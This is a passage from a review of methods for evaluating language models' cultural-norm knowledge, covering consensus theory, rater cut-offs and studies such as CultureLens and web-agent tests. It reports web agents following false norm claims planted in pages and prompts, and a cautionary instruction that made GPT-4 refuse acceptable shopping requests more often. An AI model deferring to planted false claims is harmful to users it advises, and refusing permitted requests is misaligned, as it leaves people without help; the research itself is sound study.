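The AmaXhosa raters agreed with each other about as well as the Luo raters did, so disagreement among people doesn't explain the weak result for AmaXhosa stories. With only about 40 stories per community, the true correlation for some judges could still be 0.5, but the gap between the two communities is too large to be chance.

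The low correlations for Xichangana are less informative because the raters gave nearly all the stories low scores, with an average of 24.5, which left few differences for a judge to track. The larger problem was that every judge scored the stories 35 to 45 points too high. This error does not affect the correlation, which stays the same if a judge adds 40 points to every story. Two of the judges, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, scored Kikuyu stories 14 to 16 points too low, so no single correction would work for all five communities.

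## Telling plausible variation from norm violation

An answer key usually records one answer, but people in a community give several. To decide whether a model's unexpected answer is wrong, researchers need to find out how many people would accept it. Suppose they show 100 Indonesians the advice to open a wrapped present straight away, and 30 accept it and 70 object. The researchers still have to decide how much acceptance makes the advice a plausible variant rather than a breach.

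### Choosing a cut-off

The advice counts as a variant if the cut-off is 25%, but not if it is 50%. Researchers have set very different rules. BLEnD's multiple-choice version accepts only the most popular answer, CulturalBench requires four of five checkers to agree, and *JuICE* counts an error only if everyone who checked it agreed.

It makes sense to base the cut-off on how people will use the answer. If a newcomer hosting a party in Bandung followed it, each guest would have a 70% chance of objecting, so it is poor advice. The same answer would be accurate as a description of what some Indonesian families do.

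Two cut-offs work better than one because a small sampling error can't then turn a variant into a breach. Researchers could call an answer a breach if fewer than 10% of people accept it, a variant if more than 30% do, and contested in between. These numbers are still a choice, and if the results change a lot when the cut-offs move, researchers should report them at several settings.

Small panels can't support a fine distinction. If 30% of a community accepts an answer, three randomly chosen raters will all reject it 34% of the time (0.7³), and at least two will accept it 22% of the time. If nine of 40 raters accept an answer, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the community that accepts it is still 12% to 38%.

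### What people do and what they think is appropriate

The share also depends on what researchers ask. Borah and colleagues asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in a given situation and what would be socially appropriate. In each situation, a local norm conflicted with a personal preference, such as waiting for the host at a meal in India versus starting while the food is hot.

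In Brazil and India, people chose the personal preference for themselves more often than they judged it appropriate. Americans and South Africans did the opposite. The differences were modest overall, but they can matter for a single answer. If 40% of people would start eating early but only 10% think it appropriate, a reply that starts early is a plausible variation by the first measure and close to a norm violation by the second. The question about appropriateness is the better guide to norm violation, although it doesn't measure whether anyone would mind.

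Borah and colleagues link participants' lower agreement about their own countries to earlier research showing that people see more variety within their own group than in others. If so, unanimous agreement among outsiders is weak evidence that an answer breaches a norm. However, the study measured agreement as the share of people who chose the more common option, and chance alone makes that share higher in small groups. When three people choose at random between two options, the more common one gets 75% of the choices on average, so the comparison is fair only if the groups were of similar size.

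The models in the study often chose the same option as most people but did not reproduce how divided people were. The highest correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. Asking a model the same question under many different personas is therefore a poor substitute for asking people.

Sometimes no norm applies. Borah and colleagues took some of their situations from NormAd-ETI, a benchmark of etiquette stories from 75 countries, which labels some stories "neutral". *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026) found that this label mixes up whether a norm applies with whether the behaviour conforms to it. Models given only the country and not the rule were no better than chance at telling whether a norm applied, but well above chance at judging whether behaviour conformed. Raters should therefore answer the two questions separately. If most Indonesians say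 there is no rule about when to open a present from a close friend, opening it at once doesn't depart from any norm.

### Conversations with several acceptable replies

In *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) built a test that accepts a range of replies. Its 48 short conversations combine six situations, such as giving critical feedback, with eight relationships, such as boss and employee. OpenAI's o3 wrote five possible replies to each opening line, with the same content in different styles. In one conversation, a friend who has failed an exam describes a new study routine, in tones that range from proud to humble across the five replies.

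Three people from each of eight countries chose the reply that best fitted their own norms. Havaldar and colleagues numbered the replies from 1 to 5 and accepted every reply within this range, after rounding:

mean choice ± 0.674 × standard deviation

If people's choices follow a bell curve, this range covers the middle half of them. This is also a chosen cut-off, and a range of one standard deviation either side of the mean would instead cover about 68%.

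The formula works badly when opinion is split. If the three people choose replies 1, 3 and 5, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so the range runs from 1.65 to 4.35, which rounds to 2 and 4. The test then accepts replies 2 and 4, which nobody chose, and rejects 1 and 5, each of which one person chose. Counting how many people accept each reply would avoid this.

Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, took the test in English in 2025. They averaged 64% for the United States and the Netherlands and 49% for India. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that models adapt best to Western ways of communicating. But when a country's three annotators disagree more, its ranges are wider and its items are easier. In the paper's example, three of the five replies count as correct, so a random choice would be correct 60% of the time. Comparing countries therefore requires a separate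 chance level for each one.

### Inferring the shared answer from agreement

Anthropologists faced a similar problem long before language models. They often know neither the right answers to their questions nor which of the people they interview know them. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement. Their method, cultural consensus theory, makes three assumptions:

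- Everyone in the sample draws on the same answer key.
- Each person answers independently.
- Each person has one level of competence for all the questions, which means that the questions are equally hard.

Competence, written D, is the probability that a person knows the answer to a question. Someone who doesn't know guesses at random among L options. Suppose one person has a competence of 0.8, another has 0.5, and the questions have four options. They can give the same answer in four ways:

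| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both know the answer | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.400 |
| Only the more competent person knows, and the other guesses right | 0.8 × 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.100 |
| Only the less competent person knows, and the other guesses right | 0.2 × 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.025 |
| Neither knows, and both make the same guess | 0.2 × 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.025 |
| Total | 0.550 |

The four cases add up to a short formula:

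expected agreement = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / L

Here that is 0.40 + 0.60/4 = 0.55. Researchers work backwards from the agreement they observe, using the same correction for guessing as for test scores:

D₁D₂ = (L × agreement − 1) / (L − 1) = (4 × 0.55 − 1) / 3 = 0.40

This gives only the product of the two competences, and separating them requires a third person. If that person's corrected agreement is 0.48 with the first and 0.30 with the second, the first person's competence is √(0.40 × 0.48 / 0.30), or 0.8. With more people, there are more equations than unknowns, and a program finds the competences that fit best.

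Researchers then infer the answer key, giving more weight to more competent people, so the inferred answer can differ from the majority's. On true/false questions, someone with a competence of 0.8 is right 90% of the time and someone with 0.2 is right 60% of the time. If one person with 0.8 says "true" and two with 0.2 say "false", the probability that "true" is correct is 80%.

Romney and colleagues checked the method on 41 students who took a general-knowledge test of 40 true/false questions. Without using the real answers, they estimated each student's competence and recovered 39 of the 40 answers. The competence estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores. The method missed a question about the film *Spartacus* because most students wrongly believed that its star was called Burton. Consensus is better evidence about norms than about facts like this, because a norm depends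 on what community members expect of one another.

When the assumptions hold and average competence is 0.7, only nine people are needed to settle 95% of true/false questions with 99% confidence. But Romney and colleagues warn against putting much faith in the inferred answer to any particular question, since it may be harder than the rest or not belong with them. This matters here because a dispute over a model's answer often concerns a single item. The method also infers one correct answer per question, so it can't by itself show that two answers are both acceptable.

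### Testing for a single answer key

The theory provides a check on whether a single answer key is justified. Researchers put the corrected agreement between each pair of people into a square table. If people share a key and differ only in competence, one set of competences reproduces nearly the whole table. Eigenvalues measure how much of the table each pattern accounts for. The first eigenvalue should be several times as large as the second, and all the estimated competences should be positive.

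Romney and colleagues applied this test to interviews about 27 diseases in a Guatemalan town. When 24 people said which diseases were contagious, the first four patterns accounted for 69%, 8%, 5% and 3% of the variation, so the data passed easily. The answers from 23 people about which diseases needed hot or cold medicines failed the test, because the figures were 23%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and 11 people had negative values.

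A failed test can mean that the topic isn't a matter of shared culture, that people don't hold the same beliefs about it, that something went wrong with the questions, or that there are two or more groups, each with its own key. Romney and colleagues looked for a separate group by analysing only the 12 people with positive values. They found no single shared pattern there either, so they concluded that the town had no coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold medicines.

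After a failed test, a model's departure from the most common answer is poor evidence that it broke a norm. Some items may still have a clear answer. In the hot and cold data, for example, 20 of the 23 people gave the same answer for rheumatism.

Gürkan and Suchow (2024), in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, extended the theory to allow for several keys. In a survey of 2,105 American adults about the risks, benefits and regulation of AI, they found four groups with different shared beliefs, containing 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. A single American key based on the largest group would have misrepresented the other 42% of the sample.

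Passing the eigenvalue test doesn't rule out a minority with its own norm. Suppose 27 of 30 people know one version of a wedding custom perfectly, and the other three know another version equally well. After correction for guessing, the two groups agree on a fifth of the answers. The first eigenvalue is then about 27 and the second about 3, so the data pass. The estimated competence is about 1 for the majority and 0.2 for the minority, which wrongly suggests that those three people know little about the custom.

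Researchers also have to judge how much larger the first eigenvalue must be. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) proposes a different way to assess the fit, but researchers using any such measure still have to decide what fit is good enough.

### Consensus among models

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied cultural consensus theory to language models. It compared ten models with people in ten countries, using World Values Survey questions from 12 domains, such as corruption and religion. Five of the countries were ethnically diverse, including Malaysia and Peru, and five were less so, including Japan and Greece. The models, most of which are now old, included GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 120B and several from the Llama and Qwen families.

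The table compares consensus answers estimated separately from people and from models for each country and domain. It shows how often the two sets matched after rounding. It also shows how much more of the variation the first factor explained among models than among people, which indicates how much more closely the models agreed. Each cell gives the average for the diverse countries first, then the average for the less diverse ones.

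| Domain | Matching consensus answers | Extra agreement among models |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.80 / 0.88 | +0.23 / +0.12 |
| Religious values | 1.00 / 0.80 | +0.17 / +0.18 |
| Science and technology | 0.36 / 0.48 | +0.20 / +0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.44 / 0.36 | −0.03 / −0.31 |

On corruption and religion, the models' answers matched people's consensus but exaggerated its strength. On science and technology, the models' answers agreed with one another but not with people's. On well-being in the less diverse countries, the models' answers agreed with one another much less than people's did. An LLM judge that exaggerates a community's consensus may mark ordinary local differences as wrong.

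The size of the exaggeration is uncertain because the 60 model "respondents" are ten models, each answering under six prompts, which violates the assumption that respondents answer independently. Suppose the answers of any two people correlate at 0.3, as do those of any two different models, and each model answers identically under all six prompts. The first factor would explain about 30% of the variation among 1,000 people but 37% among the 60 model rows. A difference of 7 percentage points can therefore appear even when models agree no more than people do. The differences for corruption, religion and science are larger than that, but several in other domains are not.

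The domains aren't equally hard to match either. It is harder to get the same whole number on the science questions, which used a scale from 1 to 10, than on the corruption questions, which used a scale from 1 to 4. The well-being questions asked whether people's families had recently gone without things such as food, medicine or shelter. If most Germans answer "never", that shows they have similar living conditions, not that they share a norm.

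In some domains, models had higher average competence than people. Pothugunta and Lalor point out that this means the models' answers were closer to the majority's, not that they understood the culture better. Their competence calculation also ignores the minus sign on negative values, so someone who consistently disagrees with the consensus can score as highly as someone who consistently agrees. Romney and colleagues instead treated negative values as a sign that the theory didn't fit the data.

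### Differences between societies

A model also has to know how norms differ between societies. The September 2026 study of everyday norms by Eriksson and colleagues suggests this knowledge is weak. The four models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, estimated differences between societies at 43% to 49% of their measured size. If one society rated a behaviour 1 and another rated it −1, a model with this tendency would put them less than one point apart instead of two.

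The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting. For the average scenario, their estimates correlated with people's ratings at only 0.23 to 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences when they consider the behaviour vulgar.

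All four models tended to judge behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. A model with this bias would report too many norm violations if used as a judge. The models also understated differences between societies, so a judge might flag behaviour that one society accepts and miss behaviour that another rejects.

The way the models were prompted may explain part of the problem. In a smaller test, prompting in the language of the local survey removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model. But the added variation matched the real variation better in only two of the four models.

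The human ratings are also limited because, on average, 70% of each society's participants were students, and the samples weren't nationally representative. Using only the students' ratings hardly changed the differences between societies, but this doesn't show how older people or people outside universities would answer. The study also compared averages, so a society with a rating near zero could be indifferent to a behaviour or sharply divided about it. Researchers would need the individual ratings to tell a variant from a breach.

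### Minorities and reasons for disagreement

Any rule based on majority acceptance can misclassify a minority's custom as an error. AlKhamissi and colleagues object that many benchmarks treat the majority's judgment as the truth and discard disagreement as noise, although arguing over norms is part of cultural life. They recommend that researchers record where people disagree and allow more than one correct answer.

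Reporting acceptance by group is a practical way to do this. Suppose 80% of a country belongs to one religious community and 20% to another. Only 5% of the larger community accepts a certain funeral custom, compared with 90% of the smaller one. Overall acceptance is 22%, below a cut-off of 25%. The separate figures show that the custom is normal in the smaller community and close to a breach in the larger one, so good advice depends on which community is holding the funeral.

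This requires enough raters from each group. A sample of 40 people that mirrored this country would include only eight from the smaller community. Researchers can instead recruit equal numbers from both and weight the results when they need a national figure. They should also choose the groups before seeing the answers, because if they try enough ways of dividing people, some groups will differ by chance.

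Publishing individual votes lets others check how contested an item was. Liang and colleagues released all three votes on each norm in their benchmark of universal and local norms, and flagged the 2.56% on which annotators split. That share is low partly because they had already removed norms that fewer than two of the three annotators supported.

Written reasons can show why people disagree, which votes alone don't. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) had Arabic speakers from five countries rate how culturally appropriate models' answers were, from 1 to 5, and explain every rating. Three people rated each of 9,738 answers. The researchers then examined the 50 answers with the widest spread of ratings, all of which had received both a 1 and a 5. In almost all of them, both sides gave coherent reasons. The raters mostly disagreed about whether a good answer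 should take an explicit Arab-Islamic position or present several views evenly.

An average rating would hide such a dispute. Asking raters for their reasons also helps when they agree that an answer is bad. Gemini 3.1 and Fanar 2.0, a model built for Arabic, had almost identical average ratings of 3.84 and 3.83. Raters who gave Gemini low scores cited a secular or Western framing in 28% of their explanations and factual or scriptural errors in 6%. For Fanar, the figures were 6% and 29%. A low score for Gemini was therefore more likely to reflect a breach of the raters' norms, while a low score for Fanar was more likely to reflect a mistake, such as an invented religious quotation.

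Even detailed figures by group do not settle whose acceptance should count. If most managers find it acceptable to call staff in on a religious holiday but most staff do not, the managers' approval is weak evidence that the practice is a harmless local variant.

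## Telling missing knowledge from unused knowledge

The models Uzor and colleagues tested picked the right Igbo custom from a list but could rarely explain it. Those tested by Liang and colleagues labelled norms correctly but then accepted false statements about them. The tasks differed as well as the formats, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to unused knowledge. A cleaner design keeps the question the same and changes only what the model is told in the prompt.

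Suppose a model advises a host to open a wrapped present at once. Researchers can ask again with Indonesia named, and again with the Indonesian norm stated:

| When the advice becomes right | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Once the prompt names the country | The model had the norm, but the first prompt did not trigger it |
| Only once the prompt states the norm | The norm was missing, or the model did not retrieve it |
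| Never | The model has trouble applying the norm |

### From a country to an explicit rule

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) used an early version of this design. It turned etiquette norms from Cultural Atlas into 2,633 short stories covering 75 countries. In one, Sarah eats with her left hand, and the model classifies this as acceptable ("yes"), unacceptable ("no") or "neutral". The prompt gives either the country (India), the country and a general value (hygiene in dining), or the rule itself (avoid eating with your left hand).

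The best models of the time scored 51% to 56% when given only the country and 59% to 63% when also given the value, while GPT-4 scored 87.6% when given the rule. Two graduate students scored 95.6% with the rule, but nobody measured how well people do with only the country. These results suggest that the models could apply most rules when given them, but either didn't know the rules or failed to retrieve them on their own.

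The "neutral" stories weaken that conclusion. Rao and colleagues paired each of these stories with a rule that has no bearing on it, so "neutral" means that the rule is irrelevant. A model that sees only a country never sees the rule, and no amount of cultural knowledge would tell it that "neutral" is the right answer. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* reran the test with newer models in November 2026. Its results for each label make it possible to calculate scores without the neutral stories:

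| | Country only | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, all stories | 65% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, without neutral stories | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, all stories | 56% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, without neutral stories | 80% | 97% |

Gemini's apparent gap almost disappears. GPT-5.6 Luna still gains 17 points when given the rule, nearly all on stories about unacceptable behaviour. It rejected 62% of that behaviour when given the country and 96% when given the rule, so it seems to approve of actions when it has no relevant norm to apply.

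### Naming the country

When researchers asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", which is right for most pumpkins there. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce the explicit–implicit localization gap. The researchers gave seven models, all now old, questions with one American and one local option. They compared accuracy on questions asked in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali with accuracy on questions asked in English after a line such as "I live in Turkey".

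Accuracy was usually more than 10 points higher with the line than without it, and 68 points higher for Aya-8B on the Bengali questions. This gap was smaller for larger models (22 points for Gemma 2 27B and 35 for Gemma 2 9B). Starting the prompt with a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, removed much of the gap.

The comparison changes the language as well as the cue, so part of the gap may come from weak Bengali. The size of the gap also depends on the questions. For Gemma 2 9B, the cue raised the share of local answers from 43% to 100% on questions about cities, but only from 75% to 86% on questions from CulturalBench. Once the prompt mentions Turkey, a model only has to recognise which of two cities is Turkish. The American city isn't clearly wrong without the cue, since a Turkish speaker may live in Chicago. Without a cue, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the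 city questions, which seems reasonable.

Veselovsky and colleagues also looked for the knowledge inside Gemma 2 9B. They measured how the model's internal activity changed when a prompt named the country, then added that change while the model processed prompts that didn't name it. Adding a change measured only on questions about names raised the share of local answers to questions about cities from 43% to 67%. Since the change came from different questions, the information about which cities were local must already have been in the model. On CulturalBench, however, adding the same change raised the score by less than two points.

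In open generation, naming the country made stories more alike and, according to an LLM judge, more stereotyped. A prompt with such a cue therefore shows what a model can do, but not what it does for users who never mention where they live.

### Eight versions of the same question

CultureLens, which Arif and colleagues published in October 2026, applies the design to 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. Each scenario has a documented norm and a contradictory one, such as "Gifts are opened immediately upon receiving" for Indonesia. For 3,495 of them, the researchers also wrote a sentence about a relevant value. Three open models answered under eight conditions, both by choosing between two options and by giving advice in their own words. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of right choices, and the second is the percentage of free answers that two LLM judges considered aligned with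 the documented norm:

| Added to the question | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.9 / 43.7 | 77.8 / 40.4 | 75.9 / 51.9 |
| Country | 75.6 / 58.2 | 83.7 / 63.2 | 87.3 / 74.5 |
| Value | 81.6 / 64.3 | 94.1 / 60.8 | 93.4 / 75.1 |
| True norm | 85.6 / 76.0 | 97.8 / 77.4 | 95.3 / 82.4 |
| Country and value | 85.4 / 75.9 | 93.5 / 77.8 | 95.5 / 88.8 |
| True norm and country | 93.4 / 92.6 | 98.1 / 93.1 | 98.3 / 95.5 |
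| True norm, country and value | 94.7 / 93.2 | 98.9 / 91.8 | 99.5 / 98.1 |
| Contradictory norm and country | 36.0 / 17.6 | 29.1 / 16.2 | 44.0 / 42.9 |

The rows with a value cover only the 3,495 scenarios that have one, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

Qwen's free answers followed the documented norm 51.9% of the time when the question did not name the country. Naming the country added 22.6 points, which suggests that Qwen knew some norms but did not use them without that cue. Stating the norm as well added another 21.0 points, for norms that Qwen either did not know or did not retrieve, and 4.5% of answers failed even then. The two gains and the final failure rate were 14.5 points, 34.4 points and 7.4% for Llama, and 22.8 points, 29.9 points and 6.9% for Gemma. The gains are net, since the extra information also made some answers worse.

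Some of the norms in the second group were unused rather than missing. With only the country named, Qwen chose the right option but failed to give the matching advice in 16.5% of scenarios. Lucky guesses inflate that figure. In another 9.0% of scenarios, Qwen got both the choice and the advice wrong. If those wrong choices were blind guesses between two options, about as many guesses would have been right by luck, and subtracting these leaves 7.5% of scenarios in which Qwen recognised a norm but did not use it. The same calculation gives 11.6% for Llama and 14.6% for Gemma.

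A model can also fail when the prompt states the norm because it rejects the norm, not because it can't apply it. Outside five English-speaking countries, when a true norm went against a model's usual advice, the models followed it 61% to 67% of the time if the prompt didn't name the country and 88% to 92% if it did. Qwen, for example, described a Saudi gesture for "come here" as incorrect or even rude, but accepted it once the prompt mentioned Saudi Arabia. Researchers should therefore state both the norm and the country before concluding that a model has trouble applying a norm.

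### When a false norm overrides the right answer

Following a true norm is weak evidence of understanding if the model also follows false ones. When the prompt named only the country, Llama wrote that declining a second helping is polite in Sweden. When the prompt stated the opposite, Llama wrote that declining is impolite. Across the benchmark, adding a contradictory norm to the prompt lowered the share of aligned free answers by 32 to 47 percentage points compared with naming only the country.

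Qwen adopted false norms less often than Llama and Gemma did. When a stated norm went against the advice a model would otherwise have given, all three models adopted about 85% of the true norms, but Qwen adopted only 49% of the false ones, compared with 74% to 77% for the other two.

Arif and colleagues tested whether the false norm had erased what the models knew or merely overridden it. They first used probes, which are simple programs trained to predict something from a model's internal activity. These probes used the activity just before the answer began to predict whether the model would give the documented advice despite the false norm. They scored 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.92 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores barely changed on scenarios that the models got right from the country alone, so the probes were not just detecting which norms the models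 knew.

The probes show that the outcome is largely settled before the first word, but not what settles it. The researchers therefore interfered with the processing. In Llama and Gemma, they stopped everything after the user's message, including the answer, from drawing directly on the words of the false norm. Qwen's design doesn't allow this, so they overwrote its internal record of those words instead. The table shows the percentage of aligned answers, with scenarios sorted by how the model had answered when the prompt named only the country:

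| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from the country alone, false norm left in place | 25.5% | 17.6% | 53.3% |
| Right from the country alone, false norm blocked or overwritten | 88.9% | 85.7% | 93.4% |
| Wrong from the country alone, false norm left in place | 7.3% | 7.0% | 27.1% |
| Wrong from the country alone, false norm blocked or overwritten | 13.9% | 25.8% | 22.9% |

Blocking the false norm usually restored the right answer where a model had learned the true one, so the false norm had overridden the knowledge without erasing it. It helped much less, or not at all, where the model had failed when given only the country. Blocking the false norm in four of Llama's 32 layers (the successive stages of processing) achieved 73% of the effect of blocking it in all of them. For Gemma, blocking it in six of 48 layers achieved 86%. Each model read true norms in those same layers.

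Training on good advice for each country improved cultural knowledge but weakened its use. The share of aligned answers rose by 4.5 to 11.8 points when the prompt gave only the country, but fell to between 4% and 15% when the prompt stated a false norm. Adding training examples that corrected false norms raised the share under false norms to between 85% and 92%, with similar results for eight countries left out of the training.

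That last result may partly reflect a shortcut. After this training, 85.4% of Llama's answers were aligned when the prompt stated a false norm, compared with 70.1% when it named only the country. The false norm must therefore have given Llama useful information, because the opposite of a false norm is usually the right advice. A language model wrote all the false norms, so the trained models may have learned to recognise their style and recommend the opposite.

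### What outputs alone can show

Comparing a model's answers to two versions of a prompt can help show whether it lacks knowledge or has overridden it. Arif and colleagues argue that evaluations of behaviour cannot make this distinction, which is true of a single answer, but their own study provides a second. They sorted the scenarios using the advice models gave when the prompt named only the country. If a model gives the right advice there and the wrong advice after reading a false norm, it has shown that it can produce the right answer.

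Blocking the norm in every layer adds little to this because it is almost the same as leaving the norm out of the prompt. Llama gave aligned answers 58.0% of the time with the norm blocked and 58.8% with it left out, and Gemma did so 66.5% and 68.0% of the time. The narrower intervention is more informative because it locates where the norm takes effect, which comparing outputs cannot do.

Outputs are weaker evidence that knowledge is missing. When the researchers blocked the false norm, Gemma gave aligned answers in 25.8% of the scenarios it had previously got wrong. A single answer to a prompt that gives only the country therefore probably misses some of what the model knows. Repeating the question in different words and adding a closed item would catch more of it. A model that still fails may know the norm, so researchers can say only that their tests did not find it.

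The wording of the added information also has to stay fixed. Qwen resisted 48% of false norms stated without a source, 5% of those attributed to a guide to local customs, and 91% of those followed by a user's expression of doubt. Placing the norm before the country instead of after it raised resistance by 21 to 33 percentage points across the three models. A study that attributes true norms to a guide and false ones to a user would mostly measure deference to the source.

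All the prompts were in English, and every norm came from Cultural Atlas. Some of the "false" norms may describe plausible variation, so a model that accepts one has not necessarily given bad advice.

### Right verdicts without the relevant norm

A correct answer can also mislead, because a model may reach it without using the norm the question is meant to test. *CultureForest* (June 2026) is a benchmark of 5,378 questions about 53 countries and regions, each based on three norms from Cultural Atlas. It checks whether a model knows a norm by asking whether the norm is true and, separately, whether its negation is true. The model has to get both right, which would happen a quarter of the time by random guessing.

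The models then judged four courses of action in each scenario and, as on CulturalBench-Hard, got credit only if all four verdicts were right. They did better on questions where they had passed the knowledge check for at least two of the three norms. But GPT-5.2, which passed the check less often than any other leading model, had the highest accuracy, 53%.

The published cases help to explain such successes. One norm in Nepal is that people should not push for further concessions after agreeing on a price. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly objected to a foreign buyer who did this, but largely on the grounds that reopening a confirmed deal is bad faith in most business cultures. In a Ukrainian scenario, DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected a proposal to greet people in a fixed order. Careful reading was enough to reject it, because the scenario described a relaxed gathering where people greeted each other in no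 clear order.

A third case shows a limit of the knowledge check. A model correctly rejected a Philippine passport application that left out the mother's maiden name, and its reasoning included the relevant rule. The question still counted as answered without knowledge, because that group includes questions where the model passed the check for only one of the three norms. Some correct answers in that group may therefore depend on knowing the one norm that mattered.

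Researchers could test whether a model relies on general good manners by setting the same scenario in two countries with opposite norms. If it does, it would give the same verdict in both.

Stating all three norms in the prompt improved scores on *CultureForest*, but the gains stopped growing among the larger models. The paper interprets this plateau as difficulty using knowledge. In open generation, the failures were mostly omissions. GPT-5.2's free answers violated only 0.5% of the strictest norms but neither followed nor violated 33% of them. Not all of these omissions are faults, since a sensible reply may not need to address all three norms.

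### Norms that web agents overlook

A model may also recognise a norm when asked about it but ignore it while carrying out a task. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-8B often identified a taboo correctly but failed to act safely. *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) tested the same requests in ordinary chat and with web agents, models that operate websites step by step. In one request, a user wants to buy a loudly ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby, although clocks are considered unlucky presents there.

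The table shows how often the 2024 models acknowledged that such a request broke a norm, as judged by GPT-4o:

| | Chat, shopping | Agent, shopping | Chat, forum | Agent, forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 7.9% | 57.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4 | 22.0% | 5.4% | 46.9% | 6.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.1% | 12.2% | 51.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.2% | 2.5% | 53.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 9.3% | 40.8% | 5.0% |

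Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents focus on the keywords they need for the task. The reply format may also matter, because an agent responds with an action, such as typing a search, which leaves little room for a warning about clocks.

The results of changing the agent's instructions support both explanations. The researchers told it to stop and explain if a request broke a cultural norm, and gave it two culturally sensitive examples. GPT-4o's rate then rose to 25.7% for shopping and 50.9% for forums, so the model already had much of the knowledge but had not been using it. However, the new instructions made some models less helpful. GPT-4's helpfulness on acceptable shopping requests fell from 91.1% to 71.6%.

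In another test, the web pages were misleading. Shopping pages offered only unsuitable presents, and comments on forum pages claimed the opposite of the real norm, much like the contradictory norms in CultureLens. GPT-4o went along with the page in 46% of the shopping cases and 57% of the forum cases. The new instructions reduced the shopping figure to 32% but left the forum figure at 57%, so prompting an agent to notice an unsuitable request did not make it better at rejecting a false claim about a norm.

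## A mixed protocol worked through

In a paper published in March 2026, Bagheri Nezhad proposes keeping closed items, because they make models easy to compare, and adding open generation, pairwise judgments, disagreement analysis and error coding. Bagheri Nezhad argues that this mix can better distinguish between a lack of knowledge, a plausible variation and a direct breach of a norm.

A synthesis of more than 50 papers argues that combining formats reveals why a model gave an unexpected answer, but it doesn't test this. The studies it cites, such as Oh et al., Kabir et al. and Havaldar et al., show that different formats bring out different behaviour. That is a good reason to use several formats, but it doesn't prove that combining them explains unexpected answers. The synthesis also doesn't specify what order to use the formats in or how to interpret conflicting results.

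### Partial tests

No published study seems to have put the same cultural items through every step of the proposal, but several have tried parts of it.

Uzor and colleagues came closest to a mixed protocol. They asked questions about Igbo culture both as closed items, in two option orders, and as open questions. Shuffling the options significantly lowered the scores of four of the eight models. Their error labels also separated two problems that a low score would have merged. With English prompts, 93% of the open answers were mainly hallucinations. With prompts entirely in Igbo, 33% were mainly breakdowns, in which the model could no longer write coherently. But the study had no pairwise judgments and no prompts that stated the norm, and it used a single rater, which can't reveal plausible variation.

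*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* combined yes/no questions about taboos with ordinary requests that would break them. This gives four possible results, shown here for GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, in English:

| | Respected the taboo | Broke the taboo |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the taboo | 27.2% | 68.2% |
| Didn't know the taboo | 1.2% | 3.3% |

The large figure in the top right cell may overstate how much knowledge goes unused. GPT-4o mini answered only 76.1% of the yes/no questions correctly, yet the table lists the taboo as known in 95.4% of cases. There were about three such questions per taboo, so the paper probably counted a taboo as known even if the model got some of them wrong.

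*KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models answer when the prompt supplies the relevant knowledge. It gave eight models 287 Korean multiple-choice questions under three conditions: alone, with three relevant facts, and with further statements about how the facts fit together, such as which rule is the exception. On the 209 hardest questions, where two or more rules compete, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.3% unaided and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 81.8%. With the facts supplied, the eight models scored between 62.7% and 94.3%, and the further statements added 3 to 15 points. Some errors therefore came from misapplying the facts rather than lacking them. More than half of the questions derive from professional and technical exams, so the study is more informative about the method than about culture.

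Other researchers have compared languages instead of formats. *SEA-NLI* (2026) tested 17 models, in English and in local languages, on whether one statement about Southeast Asian life follows from another. If a model gets an item wrong in both languages, the paper counts it as a gap in cultural knowledge, or as a misunderstanding of the local language if the model gets it right only in English. *INCLUDE-2.0* is stricter and calls an item "knowledge-dark" only if its 23 models together do no better than chance in either language. Under both rules, a wrong answer key can look like a gap in knowledge, because models that know the real custom will be marked wrong in every language.

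A direct test of the full protocol would need models whose gaps the researchers already know. They could train one model on a set of little-known norms and withhold them from another, then check whether the protocol identifies missing knowledge only in the second.

### The gift item, step by step

The proposal could be applied to the Indonesian gift example as follows. Each prompt goes into a fresh conversation, because a model that has just been shown the option "Put it aside and open it later" may repeat it as advice.

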